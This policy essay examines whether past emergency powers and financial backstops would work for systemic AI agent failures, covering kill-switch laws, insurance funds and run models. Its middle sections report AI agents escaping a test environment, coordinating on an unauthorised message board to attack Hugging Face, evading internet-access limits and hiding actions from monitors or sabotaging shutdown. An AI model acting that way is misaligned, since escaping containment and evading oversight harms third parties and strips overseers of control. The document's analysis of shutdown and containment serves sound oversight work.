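Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 for the Korean War. The Act lets the president require companies to fill government orders first, and it lets the government pay companies to expand production. Congress has repeatedly renewed the Act and broadened its definition of national defence. It has provided at least $13.1 billion for the Act since 2020, most of it for Covid-19, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes $30.4 billion for the Act.

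In October 2026 President Trump declared oil production and refining essential to national defence and waived some of the Defense Production Act's requirements, according to Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026). CBS News reports in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) that his administration said the money would lower fuel prices, but experts doubted it. Grabow argues in *The Defense Production Act* (2026) that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a way to subsidise favoured industries.

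One strong check on the Act is that most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them. They lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress did not restore them until November. In April 2026 a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would allow compulsory priority orders only in a declared emergency or disaster. The bill would also loosen other limits, for example by no longer requiring an act of Congress before the largest purchases and subsidies. The emergency condition might not restrain presidents much, because they declare national emergencies themselves, as Trump did over energy on his first day back in office.

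That declaration also led to much wider use of section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, a 1935 provision that lets the Department of Energy order power stations to run in an emergency. In February 2021, the department used it to let Texan power stations exceed pollution limits during the freeze. The department issued 21 such orders between 1977 and 2024 and 61 in the last two years, according to National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*. More than 40 of the recent orders, counting extensions, were meant to delay the retirement of power stations, according to Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE's Use Of Emergency Authority To Prevent Coal Plant* (2026).

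In May 2025, a week before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the first of these orders required its owner to keep it available for 90 days. State regulators and the regional grid operator had already approved the plant's replacement. The department argued that the law defines an emergency broadly and leaves the judgement to officials, according to Mondaq's *DOE Orders On Availability Of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged In Court*.

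The D.C. Circuit disagreed in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). It held that the power applies only where a risk of substantial harm from too little electricity calls for immediate action by the department rather than the states. The department had acknowledged that the region had bought enough capacity for the summer of 2025. The court also warned that ordering old plants to stay open weakens the price signals that attract investment in new ones. This effect resembles moral hazard.

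The ruling came on 11 September 2026, more than a year after the 90-day order expired. On 13 November the department issued a seventh order for the same plant. The department has asked the full court to rehear the case, with support from a coalition of states led by West Virginia. The plant's owner says it has spent over $300 million keeping the plant open (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*).

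After a financial panic ends, Congress can decide whether it approves of what officials did. The department can keep renewing its orders over a shortage that might arrive within five years, because that risk has no comparable end. Anyone drafting emergency powers over AI systems would have to decide how to prevent indefinite renewal.

### Did the limits make rescues more accountable?

Supporters of the limits on emergency financial powers want elected politicians to answer for rescues and investors to stop counting on being rescued. The first aim has largely been achieved. A Treasury secretary approved each of the Fed's emergency programmes in 2020 and 2023, and Congress withdrew money it no longer wanted the Fed to use. The Fed also published borrowers' names, though it delayed naming the banks that borrowed in 2023. Immediate publication might have scared banks away, as it did when the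 Reconstruction Finance Corporation's borrowers became public in 1932.

The evidence on moral hazard is less encouraging. Dodd–Frank forbids a loan to save one reckless firm but allows a programme for a whole market. But in Farhi and Tirole's model, banks take the same risks together because they expect a general rescue. Investors seem to expect the Fed to support corporate bonds again, as it did in 2020. In 2023, officials protected Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured depositors.

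Silicon Valley Bank's shareholders and bondholders did not get the protection that Bear Stearns's had in 2008, when shareholders received $10 a share and bondholders lost nothing. Dodd–Frank explains little of this difference, because the FDIC could already close a failed bank and leave its investors with the losses, as it did with Washington Mutual in September 2008.

### Did they slow the next rescue?

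Needing the Treasury's approval seems to have caused little delay. On 17 March 2020 the Fed announced two emergency facilities with the secretary's consent, and it announced several more over the next four weeks. In March 2023 it took a weekend to set up a programme that lent to banks for up to a year and valued government-backed bonds at face value, so a bond that would sell for $85 could secure a loan of $100. Dodd–Frank requires collateral that protects taxpayers. Here the collateral could be worth less than the loan, but the borrowing bank still owed the full amount. The Treasury also pledged $25 billion against losses from the programme, drawing again on the Exchange Stabilization Fund for a purpose that had little to do with the dollar's exchange rate.

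But both secretaries wanted these programmes. In November 2020 Steven Mnuchin refused to extend several of the Fed's facilities beyond the end of the year, although the Fed said publicly it would rather keep them. His refusal did little visible harm because markets were calm, but the same refusal during a run could do a great deal of harm.

The limits on guarantees may have contributed to a bank failure in 2023. That March, the FDIC could use the systemic risk exception to protect depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank because both had failed, but it could not use it to guarantee deposits at banks that were still open. One of those banks, First Republic, lost about $100 billion of deposits in the first quarter, even though eleven large banks had placed $30 billion with it, and it failed on 1 May. A guarantee might have stopped the run. But First Republic also had large losses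 on the market value of its mortgages, so a guarantee might only have postponed its failure.

Congress can vote to restore an emergency power. In late March 2020 it temporarily allowed new guarantees of money-market funds and bank debts, though officials never needed to use them. By then the Fed had been supporting money-market funds through a lending facility for several days. But in September 2008 the House voted down the first version of the bank rescue, and American shares fell by nearly 9% that day. Depositors can empty a bank in two days, so a power that depends on a vote may come too late even if Congress is willing to grant it.

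Neither 2020 nor 2023 tested the ban on lending to a single firm, because no large non-bank came as close to collapse as AIG had. If one did, the Fed could lend to it only through a programme for which at least four other firms were eligible and which was not a disguised rescue of the first. Otherwise, officials would have to choose between bankruptcy and the FDIC's untried procedure.

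## Emergency powers, plans and funds for AI agent failures today

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department gave the AI developer Anthropic ninety minutes to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality that quickly, so it withdrew both models from everyone. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that American law has no procedure for stopping an AI system, so the department relied on its general power over exports. The Treasury improvised similarly in 2008, when it used a currency fund to guarantee money-market funds.

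The department cited a known way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and trained a filter to block it. Access returned in stages by 1 July. The episode suggests that a government can stop a model quickly if the developer cooperates. But the order cut off far more people than it named, and no rule set out what evidence could justify such an order or what would end it.

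### The Hugging Face attack

A month later, OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, with reduced safeguards. Agents in the test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*.

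| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses this publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their investigations |

Hugging Face's security team, helped by its own AI agents, took up to three days to detect and stop the intrusion, and did so without knowing where it came from. Hugging Face could defend only its own systems. OpenAI could shut down the attacking agents, but it did not connect them with the attack until nine days after it began. If the agents had moved on to a less well-defended target, nobody would have known whom to contact.

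A legal power to order a shutdown would have been of little use in those nine days, because officials would not have known which developer to give the order to. A quick way to identify whose agents were acting would probably have helped more.

OpenAI later slowed its own work. On 7 August it paused internal activities involving a new model, Astra, that did not meet stricter security controls, though Perez notes that development continued. It also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks that month and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. These pauses presumably gave it time to improve its controls, but on 20 September an agent in another training run still got around the limits on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run and then announced a much wider pause.

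Homeland Security News Wire recommends "stand-down drills", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop and checks that they can no longer reach any system. The drills should involve agents working as a team, because OpenAI's agents did things together that tests of single agents might have missed. Few organisations seem ready for this. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* reports that 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals surveyed by the software company Kiteworks had no tested way to shut down an active agent. Kiteworks sells security products, so it has an interest in finding such gaps.

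### Laws in force

The table shows the legal status of the main measures in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | What it provides in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | The European Commission can make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model |
| South Korea's informatization act | Law | The head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body |
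| Vietnam's AI law | Law | Authorities can require a suspension or recall after a serious incident |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Developers must report critical safety incidents, but officials gain no power to stop a model |
| California's Executive Order N-9-26 | Order in force | Officials must recommend changes to state law, including a kill switch |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in committee | The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown |
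| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | Companies should adopt internal controls and outside audits |

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Even a binding power can be weak. Under Korea's law, so many officials can request a stop that it is unclear who would act first, and a company can refuse if it has good cause.

The EU's power covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products and agents. A developer that ignores the Commission can be fined 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Withdrawing a model that runs on its developer's servers would presumably also stop the agents that depend on it, but the Act sets out no emergency procedure for this.

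The Act also requires a stop button on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. Companies that use such a system must suspend it if they have reason to think it is dangerous, but no public authority can press the button. An amendment that took effect in July postponed these duties to December 2027 at the earliest, according to the National Law Review.

### Bills in Congress

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. On 26 November the bill was still in a House committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

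According to Anadolu, the events that would allow the Department of Homeland Security to act include an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors, or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights (the numbers that make up the model). Unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage would also count.

The response would have to be proportionate. The department could first order the company to restrict users, reduce computing power or disable one capability, and then order a full shutdown if necessary. The company would carry out the order itself, because the bill gives officials no access to its servers. It would also have to preserve the model and its records and confirm that it had complied. It could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

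Defying an order could cost a company $20 million a day in fines. If its annual revenue were $500 million, 25 days of fines would equal a year's revenue. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue might choose to pay, since the fine would be about 15% of its daily revenue.

The bill would probably not have applied to the attack that prompted it, which began in a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill excludes incidents in structured testing and covers only systems offered to outside users. Perez adds that officials could act only after an incident, not when one was imminent, and that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for lifting it.

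Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use the power fast enough to stop an attack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he also warns that companies might meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety, and that American law does not govern Chinese systems. The nine-day delay in July supports his doubt about speed, but it is weaker evidence against requiring developers to keep a working shutdown mechanism, which would be useful to them even without a government order.

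Two bills are called the AI Emergency Button Act. The Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track one on 16 September, and the Republican congressman Tom Kean Jr introduced the other in the House eight days later, ITPro reports. Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before the new members take office in January. A new cross-party group in the House, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, plans to assess the causes of AI failures and advise Congress on its response, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, but the caucus has no power to give orders.

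### California and the White House accord

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. On 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, how California could require a kill switch, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order creates no power to stop a model. An independent organisation would regularly check that the switch worked, according to Random Length News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). The agencies must also consider adding loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face attack to the incidents that developers must report.

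Eleven days later, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. It has no provision for stopping a system, and nobody can enforce the accord.

### Limiting the powers in advance

Congress narrowed the Federal Reserve's power under section 13(3) only after the Fed had used it for individual rescues. The Cato Institute wants legislatures to limit AI emergency powers before anyone uses them. Its main concern is state governors, because many state emergency laws define a disaster so broadly that a governor could suspend unrelated laws or seize property after an AI failure.

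Cato would require objective findings, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. A declaration would lapse after about 14 days unless the legislature approved it, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. Perez proposes similar limits on orders to companies that run AI infrastructure, such as computing providers. Each order would include reasons and conditions for restarting, and would expire after a short period.

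The 2026 episodes suggest that the time limit would be easier to apply than the requirement for independent findings. If the June order had lapsed after 14 days, Anthropic could have restored full access five days earlier than it did, or Congress would have had to vote on the evidence. But METR's independent account of the Hugging Face attack appeared more than six weeks after the attack began. A government that had to wait for such an account could not act during an attack, so it would make more sense to require one to renew an order than to issue it. Cato says its reforms would still let governors respond in the first hours, but that is true only if the first finding can be provisional.

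### How often anything stops a harmful system

Perez also tried to measure how often anything stops an AI system that is causing harm. He took 1,480 reported harms and near-harms from the public AI Incident Database and used 80 to develop his method. Two language models from rival companies then each classified the other 1,400 independently, and he settled disagreements by rules he had fixed beforehand. He excluded 187 cases in which AI was incidental to the harm.

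Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213 cases, or about four in five. This rate depends on how Perez defines a stop, which excludes withdrawing a system after the harm is complete. In 2016, a security robot ran into a small child in a shopping mall and continued its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez does not count that as a stop. He does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after a car killed a pedestrian, and it is not obvious why the two cases differ.

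Automatic cut-offs made only 32 of the 241 stops. Companies, courts, regulators and infrastructure providers made the rest. In 632 of the unstopped cases, Perez judged that a stop was possible but that no one had the legal or institutional authority (506 cases) or the technology (126 cases) to make it.

The pattern differed for the 120 incidents involving agents, which he defines broadly enough to include self-driving cars. His figures imply that 82 went unstopped. In 47 of those, someone could have stopped the system but did not. Another 30 went unstopped because the technology to stop them was missing, and only 5 because the authority was missing. Giving officials more power would therefore have helped directly in few of these cases. However, only 6 of the 30 technical gaps involved software agents, and the data end before the Hugging Face attack, so they are weak evidence about the agents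 that governments now worry about.

The 80% figure is probably too high for AI failures in general. The database contains only reported incidents, so a system that someone quietly switches off in time may never appear in it. Lists of banking crises have the same defect.

### Keeping services running without AI

Shutting down an AI system can itself do damage if hospitals or banks depend on it. A security executive quoted by ITPro expects smaller companies to be most exposed, because they are likely to depend on the same few models.

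Perez finds no legal duty to keep essential services running without AI. The American rules he checked require hospitals, banks and power grids to have emergency or recovery plans, but none requires them to be able to deliver their services without AI. His search did not cover every relevant law, such as the EU rules in force since 2025 that require banks to plan for the loss of important technology suppliers. Those rules come close to such a duty but don't mention AI.

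He proposes requiring each sector to maintain a minimum service, such as sorting patients by urgency, authorising payments or supplying water. The AI Kill Switch Act contains a weaker version, under which Homeland Security could require developers to be able to move services that depend on their models to a backup or an earlier model. Switching to an earlier model helps if the fault is new to the current one, but the earlier model may have the same fault.

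### Who would pay

No government appears to have set up a fund for damage caused by AI agents. Victims would have to sue the developer or the company using the agent, and hope it had the money or insurance to pay. Since January 2026, insurers in the United States have been able to use standard policy wording to exclude generative AI from general business liability cover.

Insurers worry most that one fault could hit thousands of customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies for $1 million each. If 1% of them have an accident every year, independently of one another, the insurer pays out about $100 million a year and can plan for that. If they all have the same accident once in a century, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer owes $10 billion in that one year.

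One proposal would copy American law on nuclear accidents, which has three layers. The owners of each nuclear plant must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all reactor owners contribute afterwards, up to about $166 million per reactor, or over $15 billion in total. Above that, the owners owe nothing more and Congress decides how to compensate the victims. An AI version would make developers buy private insurance, share losses above that coverage up to a limit, and leave the rest to the government.

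Sharing losses gives companies a reason to watch one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up their own inspection body. But the United States has more than 90 reactors and only a handful of leading AI developers. Six developers paying $1 billion each would raise $6 billion, and a flaw common to their models could leave all six facing claims at once.

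The researcher Cristian Trout proposed in 2024 that the government should insure the losses no private company can cover, and charge developers a compulsory fee based on their risk. He starts from the fact that a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $2 trillion of damage. The average harm is $2 billion a year, but the developer's own average loss is at most $200 million. A safety measure that costs $500 million a year and halves the risk would save society $1 billion a year but the developer only $100 million, so the developer has no financial reason to adopt it. If the developer paid a $2 billion annual fee that halved with the risk, the measure would save it more than it cost.

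The usual objection is moral hazard. In this example, a free guarantee would remove even the $100 million incentive. A fee would restore the incentive only if it closely matched the risk, and there is no record of catastrophic AI losses to calculate it from. Trout would survey experts, including the developers, and reward honest answers, but if the resulting estimate is wrong, the fee could still be far too low.

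If hospitals and payment systems come to depend on a few AI developers, those developers may expect a rescue even if the state refuses to insure them, like the banks in Farhi and Tirole's model. They would have paid nothing for that rescue, which is a good argument for charging them beforehand.

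## Whether past backstops would work on AI agents

No state has yet had to contain a systemic failure among AI agents, so the evidence consists of analogies with past crises, a few theoretical models and some proposals. How well the analogies hold depends on the kind of failure. Agents could set off a financial run. A model that thousands of firms share could go down, or its developer could have to withdraw it. Agents could also take harmful actions that spread from one system to another.

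Six conditions recur in past successes, though few cases met all of them:

- The rescuer could supply its resource at will, as the European Central Bank could with euros.
- Expectations caused much of the harm, so a promise could reduce it.
- Officials had time to decide, such as the weekend after Silicon Valley Bank failed.
- They knew whom to help, as the Atlanta Fed did in Tampa.
- The losses were reversible, unlike the deaths after Hurricane Maria.
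- The rescuer was independent of the failure, as France's grid was in 2025 and Alameda was not in 2022.

The table applies these conditions to the three AI failures. Its entries are inferences from past crises and from the work discussed below, not the findings of any study.

| Condition | Financial run | Shared model fails | Harmful actions spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| State can supply the resource at will | Yes | No | No |
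| Expectations drive the harm | Mostly | Hardly | Hardly |
| Time to decide | Minutes to hours | Hours to days | Seconds to days |
| Officials know whom to help or stop | Banks yes, other firms less so | The developer's direct customers | Often not |
| Losses are reversible | Mostly | Mostly | Partly |
| Rescuer is independent | Partly | Only if it has a different model | Only if it has a different model |

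### Agents that set off a run

Central-bank lending is most likely to work when AI agents cause a run, because the central bank can still create the money that everyone wants. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) models such a run as a global game, much as Goldstein and Pauzner did for bank depositors.

Each investor in the model either stays or runs. Staying costs c and pays b if there is no crisis. A crisis happens if the share of investors who run exceeds the system's resilience. Human investors who try to run get out in time only with probability p, while AI investors always do. If AI makes up a share μ of investors, there is a crisis whenever resilience is below

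θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

Suppose c/b is 0.4 and human investors who run get out half the time. The threshold is 0.2 with no AI investors, 0.3 if half are AI, and 0.4 if all are. If every level of resilience from 0 to 1 is equally likely, replacing all the human investors with AI doubles the chance of a crisis from 20% to 40%. The chance rises because running is more likely to succeed, which gives each investor more reason to fear that the others will run, even though nobody in the model has become more pessimistic.

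Danielsson and Uthemann describe two further effects. First, better information makes a run more complete, because nearly everyone stays when resilience is above the threshold and runs when it is below. Second, similar models trained on similar data give agents a common signal. If that signal is precise enough relative to each investor's private information, the same conditions can lead to either calm or a run, as in Diamond and Dybvig's model.

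These two effects partly offset each other, because better private information makes investors rely less on the common signal. The model does not show which effect is larger. It also does not include how long a crisis takes, because it represents speed only as a better chance of getting out. The economists' prediction that crises will take minutes or hours instead of days or weeks is therefore a judgement, not a result of the model. It is plausible, given how fast human depositors ran on Silicon Valley Bank.

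AI could also calm markets if agents judge that a shock is manageable and hold their assets or buy what others are selling. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to smooth out small shocks and amplify large ones. The Bank of England has similar worries about agents that all react to the same trigger. The OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026) classes the danger as a hazard rather than an incident because it has not yet caused harm.

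### Lending that starts by itself

Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that agents react to news within milliseconds or seconds and that funding drains away within minutes or hours, while the official response takes days or weeks. Officials have sometimes acted much faster, as in Tampa in 1929, but even a same-day decision would come too late for a run that lasts an hour.

*How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) proposes lending facilities that open automatically when market indicators reach set levels. Banks, and possibly other firms that matter to important markets, would get cash or securities without waiting for a decision. The central bank would agree in advance what collateral it accepts and how far below the collateral's market value each loan must be.

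Such a facility could discourage speculative selling before it lends anything. Suppose a bond trades at 90 and an agent considers selling it to buy it back more cheaply. If a panic could push the price to 70, the agent might gain 20. If everyone knows that the central bank will step in at 85, the agent can gain at most 5, so it has much less reason to sell. The European Central Bank's unused promise of 2012 relied on the same logic, except that here a rule, rather than an official, would decide when to step in.

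An automatic lender also cannot inspect a firm's books to judge whether it is solvent, as an official can, so it depends entirely on collateral. If prices are falling because the assets are bad, the central bank bears the losses. An automatic facility would not have solved Silicon Valley Bank's shortage of pledged collateral.

A known trigger can also encourage firms to borrow more against the assets it protects, or to push prices towards it deliberately. Danielsson (2025) argues in an earlier set of slides, *AI and financial stability*, that a well-designed facility would keep moral hazard low but that a badly designed one would invite gaming. American law is another obstacle because the Treasury secretary has to approve each emergency programme for non-banks. For such a programme to start within seconds, the secretary would have to approve it before the crisis.

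Even if a state can create unlimited money and lend it instantly, the money still has to reach the borrower. Danielsson warns that an attack on the payment system could block a central bank's transfers.

### Five seconds in May 2010

A backstop worked at machine speed in one well-recorded case. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an American fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program sold in proportion to recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. According to the American market regulators' joint report that September, the price fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. Unfilled buy orders fell to less than 1% of their level that morning.

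At 2:45:28 p.m. the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers halted trading in the contract for five seconds. A stop order is a standing instruction to sell once the price falls to a certain level, and carrying out one can push the price low enough to set off the next. An exchange rule triggered the halt because the next stop orders would have started a chain of sales that took the price outside a preset range.

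Buyers came back during the pause. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise, even though the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. This suggests the pause helped, because the original cause of the fall was still there. But the price had also dropped far enough to attract bargain hunters, and one event isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

The pause covered only one contract, and many individual shares kept falling, with some trading for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices that differed by over 60% from those minutes earlier.

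A similar halt would be harder to impose on AI agents in general. Every trade in that contract went through one exchange's computers, and a five-second pause in trading hurt almost nobody. Agents acting across the internet have no single system that could stop them all, and some may be running services that people need. Buyers returned in 2010 partly because traders disagreed about what the contract was worth. There would be fewer such buyers if most agents ran on the same few models.

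Agents might also expect the halt and act before it. In Danielsson and Uthemann's model, a delay that reduced AI's chance of getting out to that of a human would bring the threshold in the example back from 0.4 to 0.2. But the model leaves out investors who run early because they fear a halt. Investors seem to have done this in China in January 2016, when a new rule closed the stock market for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market twice in its first four days, and regulators then dropped it. Danielsson and Uthemann add that AI might learn to get around a halt by trading in other markets.

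### When a shared model goes down

Money cannot replace a model that has stopped working, so the closest past backstops are strategic reserves and load shedding. Unlike an oil reserve, a spare model is not used up when it is used. However, running it takes computing power, which may be the real shortage.

Suppose one developer serves 40% of all demand and two others serve 30% each, running at 80% of their capacity. If the largest goes down, the others can take on only another 15% of all demand between them, leaving a quarter unserved. Grid operators decide whom to cut off in a shortage using lists prepared beforehand, and AI providers could prepare similar lists to protect hospitals and payment systems. They would also need to know which services to restart first, as grid operators do when restoring power after a total shutdown.

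Few states have such a reserve. Danielsson thinks most financial authorities cannot build models as good as the best ones, and will either use the same developers as the banks or run less capable models themselves. The exception he names is the Bank of Korea, which runs its own platform on a domestic model. Governments could also store open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These are only months behind the best models, but developers train them on much the same data, so they may share a flaw that forced the original model out of use.

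The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was a mild test of such a withdrawal. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said customers would keep access to all the company's other models. Anthropic had published its safety documentation for the two models only three days earlier, so few customers could have come to depend on them. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic redirected users to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, if its safeguards blocked their requests, according to Free Press Journal. Switching to an older model is therefore already normal practice on a small scale, but nobody has tried it with a model that hospitals or banks have used for years.

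Shutting down a model that others rely on could do more damage than the fault itself. Danielsson argues that a stock exchange can suspend trading, but nobody can simply turn off AI that other systems depend on. He also thinks AI might anticipate a shutdown and adapt. His slides contain no measurements, but the power cuts to gas facilities during the Texas freeze support his point about dependence.

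The Bank of England is nevertheless considering whether to require organisations to build in kill switches, according to Financial Institutions News' *BoE suggests AI “kill switch” needed* (2026). A switch could still be useful if officials know what depends on the system and have a substitute ready.

An outage can also turn into a bank run. Danielsson calls it a "double coincidence" when a cyberattack happens while markets are already under stress. During a panic, a missing payment that would normally look like a computer fault can look like evidence that the bank is insolvent. Central-bank lending could help with the run, but not with the outage that started it.

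### Harmful actions that spread

Bank capital works because losses are measured in money, a dollar of capital covers a dollar of any loss, and later income can replace what was lost. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, explain why harm by agents is different. There is no agreed way to measure a leaked medical record against a wrongful payment. Human reviewers who catch bad payments cannot restore deleted files by doing so, and no reserve can make leaked data secret again. A fund could compensate the victims, but it would not contain the harm.

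Circuit breakers and load shedding are closer models, because they stop a failure from spreading. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, propose several versions for markets in which agents trade services with one another:

- **Tiered circuit breakers.** The system would watch for signs such as a sudden jump in transactions between agents or one group hoarding computing power. It would first slow down or charge the agents involved, and could go as far as pausing all non-essential activity. Normal operation would resume once someone had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.
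- **Delays and small charges.** At a tenth of a cent per message, an agent that sends ten messages a day pays one cent, while one that sends ten million pays $10,000.
- **Segmentation.** An agent that runs code could not directly call one that holds private data. The request would have to pass through a slow, monitored gateway.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind present these as proposals and report no field results. The designs also assume that somebody runs the market and can set its rules. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that this is true inside one organisation but less so when several organisations' agents share a platform. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents, and it can take days to work out who they belong to, as it did in the Hugging Face attack.

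Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the Federal Reserve System, also prove some limits on what such designs can do. Their paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative, so it cannot be used to estimate how likely any of these failures is.

Their first result is that adding more agents does not reduce the risk per agent from a fault in a model they share, the problem that already worries insurers. Suppose each of a very large number of agents has a 1% chance a year of causing $1 million of damage. If the failures are independent, damage averages about $10,000 per agent even in the worst 5% of years. If one shared fault causes them all, damage in those years averages $200,000 per agent, however many agents there are.

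Using different models reduces this risk but does not remove it, because agents also influence one another. If they follow their peers more closely under stress, they can fail together even if they use different models.

Segmentation, which divides agents into isolated groups, has a clearer benefit because it limits how far a compromise can spread. Suppose each agent is connected to ten others and has a 20% chance of passing on a compromise to each. One compromised agent then infects two more on average, and a large outbreak reaches about 80% of all agents. With ten isolated groups, and each agent still connected to ten others, an outbreak from a single starting point reaches at most about 8%, though an attacker who gets into three groups can reach 24%, and one who gets into all ten can reach 80%. Cutting the chance of transmission below 10% prevents large outbreaks. But agents can persuade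 one another through ordinary messages, so blocking the technical connections may not be enough.

The strictest limit concerns actions that nobody can undo. If such an action happens at a rate Λ per year, the chance of at least one within T years is

1 − e^(−ΛT)

and monitoring does not change it. At a rate of 2% a year, the chance over ten years is 18%. Taking away the permissions behind half of these actions would cut it to under 10%. For reversible harm, monitoring can work if detecting the problem and reacting to it takes less time than the agents need to leave the safe range. The Texas operators passed a similar test in 2021 with less than five minutes to spare.

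The result about irreversible actions follows almost directly from the assumption that the action is over before any monitor can respond. That is realistic for a leaked password, but less so for an attack that takes days or a payment that a bank could hold for an hour. A compulsory delay would make some of these actions reversible, and it is consistent with Nagaraj and Lee's argument because it has to be in place beforehand. Their proof is therefore a good reason to restrict the most dangerous permissions in advance, but not to give up on stopping agents once they are running.

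### What software makes easier

Some of the obstacles that slowed past rescues hardly apply to software. Puerto Rico waited months for poles and cable, while a developer can copy a corrected model to all its servers as soon as it has one. When thousands of firms use the same model, a fault in it can affect them all, but the developer can also fix it for all of them with one repair. If an agent has only changed files, its owner may be able to restore them from a backup, an option that banks and power companies did not have for undoing past crises.

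A fast rollback may not repair systems that have already failed. On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not receive the correction, and technicians spent days repairing them by hand. AI models that run on a developer's own servers are easier to fix than those computers were, but downloaded copies are harder because the developer cannot force anyone to update or delete them.

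Tomašev and colleagues also argue that a group of agents may be easier to govern than a single very capable system, because overseers can see and regulate the messages and payments between agents more easily than the reasoning inside one model. This advantage depends on agents using monitored channels, but OpenAI's agents organised their attack on an unauthorised message board.

AI can also help the rescuers, as it did in July when Hugging Face's defenders used their own agents. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that a central bank's AI could query the banks' systems about how they would react to a planned rescue, add up the responses and repeat the process until it produced a good estimate of the overall effect. Officials lacked such an estimate in 2008 and had to guess how investors would respond to each announcement.

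AI can give advice quickly, but the quality of that advice is harder to judge. Danielsson cites a comparison with the Bank of Canada, which had estimated that 25% American tariffs would reduce Canada's GDP by 6%. An AI model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek built its own economic model in 12 seconds and estimated a reduction of 4%, with a range of 1–8%. In a crisis, officials would have to decide quickly which estimate to believe.

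AI has few financial crises to learn from, since by Danielsson's count a country has one about every 43 years. He warns that if the authorities use the same models as the banks, they will miss the same dangers and may mistake the agreement for confirmation. A central bank could check its AI's advice against a different model, but it would have few past crises to test either one on.
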